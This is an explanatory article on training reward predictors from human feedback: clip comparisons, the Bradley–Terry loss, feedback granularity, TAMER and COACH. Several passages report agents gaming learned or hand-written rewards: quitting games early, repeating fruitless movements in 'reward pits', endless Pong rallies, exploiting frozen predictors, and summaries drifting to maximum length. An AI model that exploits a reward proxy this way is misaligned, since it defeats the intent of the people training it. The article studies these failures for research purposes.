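# Learning a reward predictor from non-expert human feedback: how detailed the feedback must be

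## What a reward predictor is, and two ways feedback can differ

A reward predictor, also called a reward model, learns from human judgements how good an AI agent's behaviour is, then scores that behaviour automatically while the agent trains. It is the central component of most reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers have used RLHF to teach simulated robots to do backflips and, most visibly, to turn language models into assistants that follow instructions. The human judgements can differ in how detailed they are and in the expertise of the person giving them. A person with two sentences of instructions may make a quick choice, or a specialist may mark the agent's work line by line.

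### Reinforcement learning and the missing reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each step it observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The agent chooses actions using a policy, which in modern systems is usually a neural network that takes in the state and outputs a probability for each possible action. Training adjusts the network so that actions that led to a high total reward become more likely. The total is normally a discounted sum, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The rewards are the agent's only definition of the task, so if they are wrong, it learns the wrong task.

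It is easy to write a reward for chess, where a win can earn one point and a loss nothing. For most tasks people want done, it is harder. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and there is no obvious formula for judging a scrambled egg from camera pixels and joint angles. An engineer can write an approximation, but the agent will then maximise the approximation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that collected intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points. Rewarding only final success removes some of these loopholes, but an agent that hardly ever succeeds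 then hardly ever gets a signal to learn from.

A person could in principle watch the agent and assign rewards directly. But deep reinforcement learning often needs hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and Christiano and colleagues call direct human reward prohibitively expensive at that scale. Kaufmann and colleagues add that people struggle to rate individual actions with consistent numbers, and that the agent would have to wait for each rating.

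People can judge a small sample of an agent's behaviour, and a model can be fitted to their answers. In the system of Christiano and colleagues, three processes run at the same time. The policy acts, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts it towards higher predicted reward. The system selects pieces of the resulting behaviour and sends them to a person to judge. A second neural network, the reward predictor, learns to reproduce the judgements collected so far, and the policy receives its scores as rewards. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the agent relied on the predictor's extrapolation for the rest.

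The same scheme applies to language models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) treat the prompt as the state, the response as the action, and the policy as the probability that the model assigns to each possible response. Engineers often build the predictor from a pretrained language model by replacing its output layer with one that produces a single number. Where a program can check the result, as with a numerical answer or code, developers can use the check as the reward instead of a predictor. Liu and colleagues regard such verifiable rewards as a complement to human feedback rather than a replacement, because a checker usually captures only a narrow notion of quality and leaves out things like tone, safety and helpfulness.

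### A solution in ten steps

Suppose a language model receives this problem: a rectangle is 3 metres longer than it is wide, and its area is 40 square metres; what is its perimeter? The model writes:

1. Let the width be *w*.
2. Then the length is *w* + 3.
3. The area gives *w*(*w* + 3) = 40.
4. Expanding, *w*² + 3*w* = 40.
5. So *w*² + 3*w* − 40 = 0.
6. This factors as (*w* − 8)(*w* + 5) = 0.
7. So *w* = 8 or *w* = −5.
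8. A width cannot be negative, so *w* = 8.
9. The length is 8 + 3 = 11.
10. The perimeter is 2(8 + 11) = 38.

The correct answer is 26. The signs in line 6 are reversed. The factors should be (*w* + 8)(*w* − 5), which give a width of 5 and a length of 8. Lines 7 to 10 follow correctly from that mistake.

The whole solution, all ten lines, is a trajectory, which means one complete attempt at the task. Much of the literature calls this an "episode". A segment is an unbroken stretch of a trajectory, such as lines 4 to 6, or a clip of a second or two from a video game. An evaluator who reads all ten lines and writes "wrong" at the bottom has given a trajectory label, and training on such labels is called outcome supervision. An evaluator who marks each line with a tick or a cross has given ten step labels, and training on those is called process supervision.

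The designer partly decides what counts as a step. Here each step is a line, so the state before line 6 is the problem plus the first five lines, and the action is line 6. A step could also be a single word. In the simplified formulation that Liu and colleagues describe, the entire response is one action, so the solution has only one step and the two kinds of label no longer differ.

### Granularity in time, by aspect and in the answer scale

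Kaufmann and colleagues define granularity by how much behaviour the evaluator judges at once, from recordings of whole episodes to partial segments to individual steps. Coarse feedback gives the evaluator more context and covers more behaviour per judgement, but doesn't show which part of the behaviour led to the judgement. They write that finer feedback is much easier to learn from but often impractical or tedious to give. They count a type of feedback as episode-level only if it *requires* whole episodes, so a method that works on clips but could also take full recordings is segment-level.

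That definition covers only time, but feedback can be coarse or fine in other ways. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) sorts feedback along nine dimensions. Its scale for time resembles the survey's but adds a coarser level for remarks about an agent's behaviour in general, such as "you should not fold shirts". Two of its other dimensions concern how finely a judgement divides things.

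One is what they call content level, meaning whether the evaluator judges an instance of behaviour as it stands or some feature of it. In practice, the choice is often between one overall verdict and separate verdicts on several criteria, or granularity by aspect. The rectangle solution fails on correctness, but its layout is clear and every line comes with a reason. A single verdict combines these judgements using weights that only the evaluator knows, so two people can agree on every criterion and still give different marks. Metz and colleagues expect judgements about features to generalise more broadly than judgements about single instances, but Kaufmann and colleagues warn that people may find abstract judgements harder to make than intuitive ones about a concrete piece of behaviour.

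The remaining dimension is the number of answers the evaluator can choose from, which Metz and colleagues call choice set size. The coarsest feedback has two options, such as thumbs up or thumbs down, or the better of two solutions. A rating from 1 to 10 is finer, and a slider is finer still. A two-way choice carries at most one bit of information and a ten-point score at most about 3.3, so the score can be more informative, but only if people can use the scale consistently. Metz and colleagues suggest that people answer more consistently when the options are fewer and more distinct, and that pairwise choices may therefore vary less than scores, though they did not measure this themselves.

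Feedback can also be either relative or absolute, regardless of how fine it is. Choosing between two solutions is relative, while scoring one of them is absolute. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is absolute and has two possible answers, whereas a ranking of five solutions is relative and has 120. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons determine only differences in reward. Adding five points to every solution's reward would leave every comparison unchanged. A predictor fitted only to comparisons can therefore put one solution above another without indicating whether either is good.

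Time, aspect and scale vary independently. A teacher who marks each of the ten lines of a solution right or wrong gives feedback that is fine in time but coarse in scale. A single score of 63 out of 100 for the whole solution is fine in scale but coarse in time. "Detailed feedback" could describe either, so it helps to ask which one someone means.

### Granularity is not expertise

None of this depends on who the evaluator is. Metz and colleagues treat knowledge separately, as part of the effort that feedback demands. They note that some tasks require rare specialist knowledge, while large parts of the population can judge other tasks. Combining the two questions gives four cases.

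| | One verdict on everything shown | Separate verdicts on the parts |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrained evaluators** | Contractors with one or two sentences of instruction choose the better of two short clips (Christiano and colleagues) | People watch an agent play Atari Bowling and score its moves as it plays (Warnell and colleagues) |
| **Experts** | A doctor reads a chatbot's whole reply to a patient and passes or fails it | A mathematician marks every line of a proof; an examiner scores an essay criterion by criterion |

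The examples in the expert row come from ordinary professional work, though developers have also collected mathematical solutions with a label on each step in order to train predictors.

The labels in the Bowling example are only roughly step labels, because each one is spread over a few seconds of play. The example comes from *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), which extended TAMER, an older framework in which a human trainer watches the agent and signals approval or disapproval in real time. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes the TAMER signal as −1, 0 or +1, attached to an action in a state. A person cannot react to each move of a fast game, so *Deep TAMER* applies each signal to everything the agent did between 0.2 and 4 seconds earlier. The original TAMER had a similar device for agents that make rapid decisions, according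 to *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017).

An "expert" can be someone who performs a task well or someone who can judge how well it was done. In the same experiment, trainers who gave 15 minutes of feedback produced agents that often bowled better than the trainers themselves. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* takes this as confirmation that trainers need not be experts at performing the task. The trainers did still need to recognise good play, which is easy in bowling because anyone can see how many pins fell. An untrained person may not be able to recognise a good reply to a patient. In the table, an expert is someone with the knowledge to judge the work, whether or not they could do it.

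Many comparisons of "coarse non-expert" feedback with "detailed expert" feedback compare the top left cell with the bottom right one, so they change both the level of detail and the labeler's knowledge. If the detailed expert labels produce a better agent, the cause may be the detail, the knowledge, or the combination. A bare pass or fail from the doctor might have worked just as well, as might detailed labels from untrained people with a good checklist.

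Expertise and detail are easy to confuse because sensible design often pairs them. For specialist tasks, Metz and colleagues recommend going to domain experts and, since their time is scarce, giving them rich ways to express what they know. For everyday tasks, they suggest that simplicity and low cost may matter more. A team that follows both pieces of advice gets detailed feedback from experts and simple feedback from everyone else, so it cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of detail. Separating them requires either asking the same people for two levels of detail or asking experts and non-experts the same question.

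### How labels mislead a predictor

*Label noise* is random error in judgements, such as when an evaluator misreads a line or presses the wrong key. It averages out when judgements are combined. If five people each independently have a 20% chance of misjudging line 6, their majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. Christiano and colleagues account for noise in their predictor by assuming a 10% chance that the evaluator answers at random, since people occasionally make mistakes even when the difference between two clips is obvious.

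*Label bias* is error that evaluators share, so adding evaluators does not correct it. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an agent whose behaviour looked right only from the camera angle the evaluators saw. Metz and colleagues note that bias is hard to measure without a set of cases whose correct labels are already known.

*Credit assignment* means working out which steps caused a good or bad result. The label "wrong" on the rectangle solution applies to all ten lines, although only line 6 contains an error. A correct answer can also mislead. If a solver makes the error in line 6, then picks −5 as the width and drops the minus sign, the two errors lead to the correct answer, 26, and a label based on the final answer rewards both.

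*Coverage* is how well the labelled data include the situations that the trained policy will encounter. Liu and colleagues point out that as the policy learns, it may come to favour responses that were rare or absent in the labelled data. A predictor fitted to solutions that spell out every line gives unreliable scores when the policy starts to skip the factoring. Training then pushes the policy towards solutions whose scores are too high.

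## Training a predictor from clip comparisons by untrained people

Collecting labels while a policy trains is one way to keep the labelled data close to the policy's current behaviour. Christiano and colleagues built their 2017 system this way, and researchers still use it as a starting point. Most of their evaluators were contractors who knew neither the tasks nor the algorithm. Each label was a choice between two clips of one to two seconds, so it covered a fairly short stretch of behaviour but didn't record how much better the chosen clip was or in which respects.

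### The training loop

1. **Collect trajectories.** The policy acts in its environment. It starts with random weights, so its early behaviour is close to random.
2. **Cut segments.** The system cuts short clips out of the recordings. For simulated robots a clip lasts 1.5 seconds, which is 15 to 60 time steps depending on the robot. For Atari games it lasts 25 steps, or about 1.7 seconds.
3. **Choose pairs.** The system draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs and keeps the ones on which an ensemble of three reward predictors disagrees most.
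4. **Ask for a preference.** An evaluator watches both clips and answers "left", "right", "tie" or "can't tell". The system discards the pairs marked "can't tell".
5. **Fit the predictors.** Each predictor adjusts its weights so that the recorded answers become more probable.
6. **Train the policy.** The system rescales the three predictors' outputs and averages them. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to collect more of this predicted reward.
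7. **Repeat.** The changed policy produces new behaviour, and the system cuts new clips from it.

These steps run in parallel, and people are asked for comparisons more often early in training than later. For the robots, a quarter of all comparisons show the random starting policy, and the rate of comparisons has halved by the time the agent has taken 2 million timesteps. For Atari, people answer 500 comparisons before the policy starts to learn. The Atari predictors also train on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that old labels don't outweigh new ones.

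Christiano and colleagues took care to make the labels the agent's only source of information about the task. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen. They also hid the ends of episodes, because if an episode ends whenever a robot falls over, the agent can learn from the ending that falling is bad.

Training can fail without the rescaling in step 6. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of the reward, so the system shifts the predicted rewards to an average of zero and gives them a fixed spread. In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz (2018) describes rebuilding the system as a side project. He spent a couple of months on failed runs before he traced them to faulty normalisation of rewards and pixel data. Throughout that time, the predictor's accuracy on the comparisons had looked fine.

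### From one choice to a reward for every step

Suppose the predictor gives the three steps of clip A rewards of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, and the three steps of clip B rewards of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. Real clips are longer, but the arithmetic is the same. The totals are 1.5 and 0.5. To turn them into a prediction about the evaluator's answer, Christiano and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for deriving scores from pairwise choices:

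P(A preferred) = exp(1.5) / (exp(1.5) + exp(0.5)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.0)) ≈ 0.73

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals, which here is 1.0. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Elo ratings in chess likewise convert a gap in points into a chance of winning. Weighting every step equally assumes that the evaluator does not care when in the clip something happens. Researchers have since proposed other models of what people judge.

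The 10% allowance for slips lowers this probability slightly. Half of the random answers go to A, so it becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.71. The allowance has a much larger effect on surprising answers. Suppose the totals differed by 10 and the evaluator still picked the clip with the lower total. The plain formula gives that answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so fitting would change the rewards a lot to make it more likely. With the allowance, every answer has a probability of at least 5%, and this one barely changes the rewards.

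The fit minimises a cross-entropy loss, which is large when the predictor gave a low probability to what the evaluator actually answered. For one comparison it is

loss = −[μ(A) log P(A preferred) + μ(B) log P(B preferred)]

where μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0 if the evaluator chose A, the reverse if the evaluator chose B, and both are ½ for a tie. Leaving out the allowance for slips, the loss in the example is 0.31 if the evaluator chose A, 1.31 if the evaluator chose B and 0.81 for a tie. Training adds up the loss over the stored comparisons and changes the network's weights to reduce the sum.

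A tie is a usable label because it pulls the two totals together. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested the method with simulated evaluators. On a hard task with a four-legged robot, agents did better when the evaluator could declare near-equal clips a tie than when it always named the better one. But agents often performed poorly when the evaluator flipped one answer in ten. The formula *B-Pref* used to fit the predictor does not allow for such mistakes.

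Now suppose the evaluator chose A, and follow the loss back to the single steps. Adding a small amount to the reward of any step in A lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − 0.73 = 0.27, whichever step it is. Taking the same amount from any step in B lowers it at the same rate. If the rewards were free-standing numbers and the fit moved each by a tenth of that rate, the result would be:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
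|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A before | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 1.500 |
| Clip A after | 0.527 | 0.827 | 0.227 | 1.581 |
| Clip B before | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| Clip B after | 0.073 | 0.273 | 0.073 | 0.419 |

The predicted probability of choosing A rises from 0.73 to 0.76, and the predicted reward for every step in a clip changes by the same amount. The allowance for slips lowers the rate to 0.25 but leaves it equal across steps. In the real system, all the steps share one network, so the actual changes are less uniform, but the label still doesn't show which step earned the preference.

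The detail has to come from many overlapping comparisons. In Pong, suppose step 2 of clip A shows the ball passing the opponent, while steps 1 and 3 show it in mid-court. Mid-court frames appear about equally often in preferred and rejected clips, so training raises and lowers their predicted rewards by amounts that mostly cancel. Frames of the ball passing the opponent appear mainly in preferred clips, so the increases in their predicted rewards accumulate. The clips need not share exactly the same frames, because the network gives similar frames similar rewards, but they must combine events in different ways. If one event always came with another, no number of comparisons would separate them.

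Comparing clips passes on information slowly, at a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time, according to Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. Their study, a follow-up to the 2017 work, added recordings of an expert playing, which typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017) reported that a researcher on the original project suggested people might point to the parts of the screen that show good behaviour.

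### Choosing pairs on which the predictors disagree

Each answer contains so little information that it seems worth choosing the questions well. Each of the three predictors trains on a different random resample of the labels. Resampling changes little where labels are plentiful, so the predictors agree there, but they tend to disagree where labels are scarce.

For each pair of clips, every predictor gives a probability that the evaluator will prefer the first clip. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, their variance is high and the system sends the pair to the evaluator. If all three are 0.5, the variance is zero and the system skips the pair. All three predictors rate the clips about equally good, so the evaluator's answer would probably change little.

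Christiano and colleagues call choosing pairs by disagreement a crude approximation. Ideally, the system would estimate how useful the answer to each question would be and ask the most useful one. On some tasks, choosing by disagreement led to worse performance than choosing pairs at random.

*S-EPOA* (2024) offers a possible reason. Suppose every predictor's estimate of a clip's total contains the same amount of random error. An error of 0.5 in the difference between two clips' totals moves the predicted probability from 0.50 to 0.62 when the true totals are equal, but only from 0.982 to 0.989 when they differ by 4. The predictors therefore disagree most about clips of nearly equal quality, which people often find the hardest to tell apart. A simulated evaluator has no such difficulty, so simulations could make the method look better than it would be with people.

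Disagreement sampling is probably not what made the 2017 system work, though later evidence is mixed. Ibarz and colleagues dropped it after finding that it did no better than random selection and slowed the predictor's updates. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) tested it on real human comparisons of summaries and found no significant improvement. But *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) uses it for all its experiments because it reliably gave the best policies among the methods that Lee and colleagues discussed. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) choose pairs at random for a set of simulated control tasks and report that a more selective method gave only a modest gain.

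### The contractors and their instructions

Contractors answered the average query in 3 to 5 seconds. An experiment with human labels took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of their time. Christiano and colleagues estimate that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing. They argue that at these costs, reducing the number of labels much further would bring little benefit.

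The contractors were told to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only what they could see in the clips, not how the agent had got into its situation. For Atari, they first played the game for five minutes, because it is often hard to tell from short clips what a game is about.

The instructions for each task were brief but specific. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first priority was for its centre to move to the right, and if the two clips were roughly tied on that, contractors were to choose the clip with the higher centre. For Ant, a four-legged robot, standing upright came first and speed to the right second. People who understood the tasks had chosen and ranked these criteria, and the contractor used them to give a single verdict. The experiments therefore show that untrained people can apply a simple criterion to short clips, but they are weaker evidence that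 untrained people could have come up with the criterion.

Christiano and colleagues also ran the system with synthetic labels to see how much human error mattered. For these labels, a program always chose the clip with the higher true reward. A third set of agents learned directly from the true reward, without a predictor.

| | Simulated robots | Atari games |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 8 | 7 |
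| Human labels per task | 700 | 5,500 |
| Runs averaged for synthetic labels | 5 | 3 |
| Runs with human labels | 1 | 1 |

### Results on robots and Atari games

With 700 labels, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight robot tasks, although training was less stable. With 1,400 synthetic labels, it did slightly better than agents that received the true reward. This surprised Christiano and colleagues, who suggest that the learned reward was better shaped, meaning that it rewarded progress towards the goal as well as reaching it. The predictor tends to give positive rewards to whatever usually comes just before high reward, so the agent gets guidance earlier.

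Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic labels to equally efficient, depending on the task, except on Ant, where they clearly beat synthetic labels. This was probably because the contractors were told to prefer a robot that stands upright. The true reward also included a hand-written bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful than the contractors' preferences.

The Atari games were harder. With 3,300 synthetic labels, the agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert they eventually got near that level but learned more slowly, and on SpaceInvaders and Breakout they improved substantially but never reached it. On most games, human labels did about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often 5,500 human labels worked about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones. Christiano and colleagues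 give three possible reasons why human labels were less effective: contractors made mistakes, different contractors labelled the same run inconsistently, and they worked at an uneven pace, which could leave too many labels on a narrow range of situations.

In Enduro, a racing game in which the player scores by overtaking, agents trained on human labels did better than agents trained on the true reward. An agent that drives at random hardly ever overtakes, so the true reward gives it almost nothing to learn from. The contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, so the reward learned from their labels guided the agent towards overtaking. Christiano and colleagues made this comparison using one learning algorithm. A different algorithm, trained on the true reward, achieved results comparable to those from human labels.

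In Qbert, the player hops around a pyramid to change the colour of its tiles. An agent trained with human labels never learned to clear the first level. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of the game are confusing and hard to judge. Ibarz and colleagues later compared Qbert predictors trained on human and on synthetic labels. Over 25 steps, the human-trained predictor missed small differences, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two. Over 1,000 steps, both predictors matched the true score well. The contractors' labels were apparently sound on average but too imprecise for the smallest distinctions.

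*Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), a blog post by three of the researchers, summarizes the Atari results more harshly, saying that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games such as Qbert and Breakout.

The human results come from one run per task, and for two of the eight robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, one of the researchers gave the feedback because time was short. A single run is weak evidence in this field. Rahtz believed his settings were fine for his simplest task, moving a dot to the middle of a square, but when he ran them three more times, they succeeded only about one time in three. The broad finding that contractors' labels come close to perfect ones on simple tasks is fairly reliable because it shows up on many tasks, but the ranking of human against synthetic labels on any one task is much less reliable.

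The follow-up by Ibarz and colleagues also makes the success on Ant and Enduro look less general. It again used contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning, this time on nine Atari games. Human labels gave better results than synthetic ones only in BeamRider, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. The contractors seem to have preferred clips in which the agent was exploring in a promising direction. This created what the paper calls "reward pits", where the agent repeated some fruitless movement because the predictor kept rewarding it. Rewarding visible progress helped in Enduro, where progress leads steadily to overtaking, but in other games it can leave the agent stuck.

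### Whose feedback taught the backflip

In the best-known result of the 2017 work, a simulated robot called the Hopper learned to backflip, land upright and flip again after 900 queries, which took less than an hour of human time. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the agent gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience over the same period. The researchers spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand and found the resulting flip much less elegant.

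Agents learned two other new behaviours from similar amounts of feedback. A two-legged robot, Half-Cheetah, learned to move forward on one leg after 800 queries. In Enduro, an agent learned to stay level with other cars instead of passing them after about 1,300 queries, though changes in the background disrupted this.

Christiano and colleagues trained the backflip and the other two novel behaviours with their own feedback, according to the section of their paper that describes these experiments. People often cite the backflip as something a non-expert taught, though. Leike and colleagues describe it that way in their post, and the introduction to the published paper also links novel behaviours to non-expert feedback. The contractors' instructions include an entry for the version of Enduro in which the car drives level with other cars, so the team may have planned to use contractors for that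 behaviour.

The 2017 work contains no test with untrained evaluators on tasks that have no reward function, which are the tasks the method is for. The authors compared the backflip clips themselves, knowing how the predictor learned from their answers and having a clear idea of the behaviour they wanted. An untrained person might well have done just as good a job, since nearly anyone can tell which of two clips looks more like a backflip.

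### What happened when they removed parts of the system

Christiano and colleagues repeated their experiments with one component changed at a time. All of these runs used synthetic labels, 700 for each robot task and about 5,500 for each Atari game. They chose pairs at random, replaced the ensemble with a single predictor, and removed a penalty that keeps the network's weights small. They plot the results of the last two changes but do not discuss them. Three other changes bear on how detailed a label should be.

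On the robot tasks, performance fell a great deal when the researchers replaced each clip with a single time step. They estimate that matching the original results would have taken far more comparisons. A comparison of two single steps gives information about fewer steps than a comparison of two clips. Human confusion from a lack of context cannot explain the loss, because a program gave the labels.

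Context also matters when people judge clips. Longer clips were significantly more helpful per clip but significantly less helpful per frame. Evaluators needed a moment to understand any clip, however short, and beyond that their time grew roughly in line with its length. Cutting clips below one or two seconds therefore saved almost no human time, as Christiano and colleagues note in the published version. They chose the shortest length at which evaluators spent most of their time viewing the clip rather than working out what was happening. For these tasks, the finest possible labels gave too little information for the time they took.

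**Comparisons against scores.** Here the program gave the exact total reward of each clip, and the predictor learned to reproduce that number. An exact score contains much more information than a choice between two clips, yet comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks. Christiano and colleagues think this is because the rewards varied widely in size, which makes the numbers hard to fit. On Atari they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, which avoids the problem, and neither format was consistently better.

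The researchers had originally chosen comparisons for a different reason, having found that people give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. This experiment used scores from a program, which are perfectly consistent, so it could not test that claim and, if anything, favored scores.

In the last variant, the predictor received labels only at the start of training. The results were poor and sometimes strange. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves.

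The predictor fails here because the feedback covers too few situations. Early clips show an agent that plays almost at random, so a predictor fitted to them captures only part of the true reward. Leike and colleagues attribute the rallies to rewards that the predictor set too high for situations on which nobody had given feedback. If people labeled clips throughout training, they would see the endless rallies and prefer clips in which the agent scores.

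Agents can exploit even a well-trained predictor once it stops learning. Ibarz and colleagues took predictors from successful runs, with labels from the whole of training, froze them and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose predictor had kept learning. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward rose while the true score collapsed. The labels had covered the situations the first agent encountered, but the new agent reached others.

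### The same fit in later systems

The 2017 results are outdated in most respects, because the tasks are easy by current standards and later methods make better use of each label. Lee and colleagues compared a modernised version of the 2017 system with a newer system, PEBBLE, which did better in most environments. PEBBLE's agent explores before anyone compares clips, so the first clips show varied behaviour. PEBBLE also recalculates the reward of all its stored experience every time the predictor changes.

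Later work has changed the fitting step much less. In *LEMUR*, Adikari and colleagues still train predictors by minimising the same cross-entropy loss under the Bradley–Terry model. They fit a separate predictor for each of several evaluators with conflicting priorities, and handle the trade-off between evaluators in the policies.

Developers of language models use the same step, with two complete responses to one prompt in place of the two clips. If the predictor scores them 1.5 and 0.5, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first response is again 0.73, and the loss is the same. A standard predictor of this kind gives each response a single score, so it does not sum over steps or divide the credit among the sentences.

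OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* was an early success. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on human feedback, produced better summaries than a 12-billion-parameter model that had only learned from examples. The evaluators tended to like longer summaries, so the models drifted to the maximum length allowed. Each policy trained against a fixed predictor, and new labels arrived only in batches between policies. A similar arrangement failed in Pong. It may have worked better here because a pretrained language model already writes readable text when training begins, so it has less new behavior to explore than an agent that starts by pressing buttons at random.

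## Choosing what the evaluator judges: single steps, short stretches or whole attempts

Clips of one to two seconds suited simulated robots and Atari games, but designers can also have people judge single actions as they happen, or whole attempts after they end. An evaluator judging a single action must guess where it will lead. After a whole attempt, the evaluator can see the outcome but has to remember everything that happened and weigh the good parts against the bad.

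### Judging single actions live

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, designed TAMER for live feedback on single actions. In their Tetris experiment, the trainer watches a piece land and, while the next piece falls, presses P to approve of the placement or N to disapprove. Pressing a key several times makes the feedback stronger, and the trainer can choose to give no feedback on a move.

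TAMER fits a model that predicts how much approval the trainer would give to each action in each state. At every time step, the agent does the following:

1. It collects any feedback on its last action and compares it with the model's prediction.
2. It adjusts the model to reduce the difference.
3. It predicts the feedback for each action now available and takes the action with the highest prediction.

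If the trainer gives no feedback, the agent skips the adjustment, because the trainer may have looked away or may be satisfied already.

Unlike an ordinary reinforcement learning agent, TAMER ignores later rewards and chooses the action with the highest predicted immediate approval. Knox and Stone argue that this is enough because an attentive trainer considers an action's long-term effects before judging it. This makes credit assignment much easier, but the trainer has to do the planning. In Tetris, for example, a piece that covers a gap does no harm until several pieces later, so the trainer has to foresee the problem when judging the move.

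People with no background in computer science could do this for Tetris after about ten minutes of practice and some advice on strategy, followed by about 15 minutes of training. An earlier paper, *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), reported that agents cleared an average of more than 50 lines by their third game, an order of magnitude faster than the best agents that learned without a trainer.

Knox and Stone gave trainers more preparation for a second task, driving an underpowered car up a hill. These trainers, who were AI students and postdocs, first drove the car themselves until they had a clear idea of the fastest route. Knox and Stone instructed them not to settle for a car that merely reached the top, and not to reward an action they expected but had not yet seen. Although pressing a key is easy, these trainers also needed a good standard of comparison and careful timing.

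In fast tasks, it is hard to tell which action feedback refers to, because people typically respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge. Knox and Stone found that trainers can label specific actions when several seconds pass between them, but not when the agent takes several actions per second. In the faster case, TAMER divides each piece of feedback among the recent actions, according to how likely the trainer was to be responding to each one. If a robot makes a decision every 33 milliseconds and TAMER spreads the feedback evenly over the window from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier, one key press covers about 18 decisions, so the trainer is in effect labelling a short segment.

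### Feedback depends on what the agent did before

TAMER assumes that an action deserves the same feedback whenever it occurs. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* tested this assumption with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided green squares. After each step, they moved a slider between −50 (a mild electric shock) and +50 (praise and treats).

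The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds, some participants saw a bad dog that walked straight through the green squares, some saw an alright dog that avoided them by a detour, and some saw a good dog that took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. Participants therefore judged the same first step, but their feedback differed:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean feedback on the same step | Median |
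|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People rewarded the detour when it was an improvement and otherwise punished it. Knox and Stone had already suspected, but not tested, that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves.

The researchers propose that such feedback resembles the *advantage* of an action, meaning how much better it is than what the agent usually does. Suppose the bad route is worth 2 points, the detour 5 and the best route 8. For a dog that usually takes the bad route, the detour's advantage is 5 − 2 = 3. For a dog that usually takes the best route, its advantage is 5 − 8 = −3. The study's results fit this only loosely. A dog that always takes the detour should get feedback near zero for taking it again, but participants punished it at least as much as the dog that had got worse. The experiment is good evidence that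 feedback depends on earlier behaviour, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

The researchers built an algorithm called COACH on this idea. Positive feedback directly makes recent actions more likely and negative feedback makes them less likely, without fitting a reward predictor. To allow for the evaluator's reaction time, COACH applies feedback to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier, and gives gradually less weight to the actions before it.

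In a test of COACH, a trainer taught five behaviours to a small wheeled robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. The trainer gave feedback with a game controller that had buttons for −1, +1 and +4. Credit from a −1 or +1 fell by half about every half second going back in time, while credit from a +4 covered minutes of earlier behaviour, so the trainer could judge either a moment or a long stretch. The robot learned each behaviour in under two minutes. For one of them, the trainer taught the robot to follow a pink ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and pressed +4. The robot then went to the cylinder without the ball.

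With the same robot, TAMER learned the three simpler behaviours but tended to forget old ones. In one demonstration, the trainer used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward, it drove forward. TAMER treats feedback as a measurement of what an action is worth, so one small reward after many large ones lowered its estimate for staying still. With COACH, any reward for staying still makes staying still more likely. However, the trainer was one of COACH's designers, and the comparison was informal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to learn from raw pixels in Minecraft and compared it with Warnell and colleagues' Deep TAMER.

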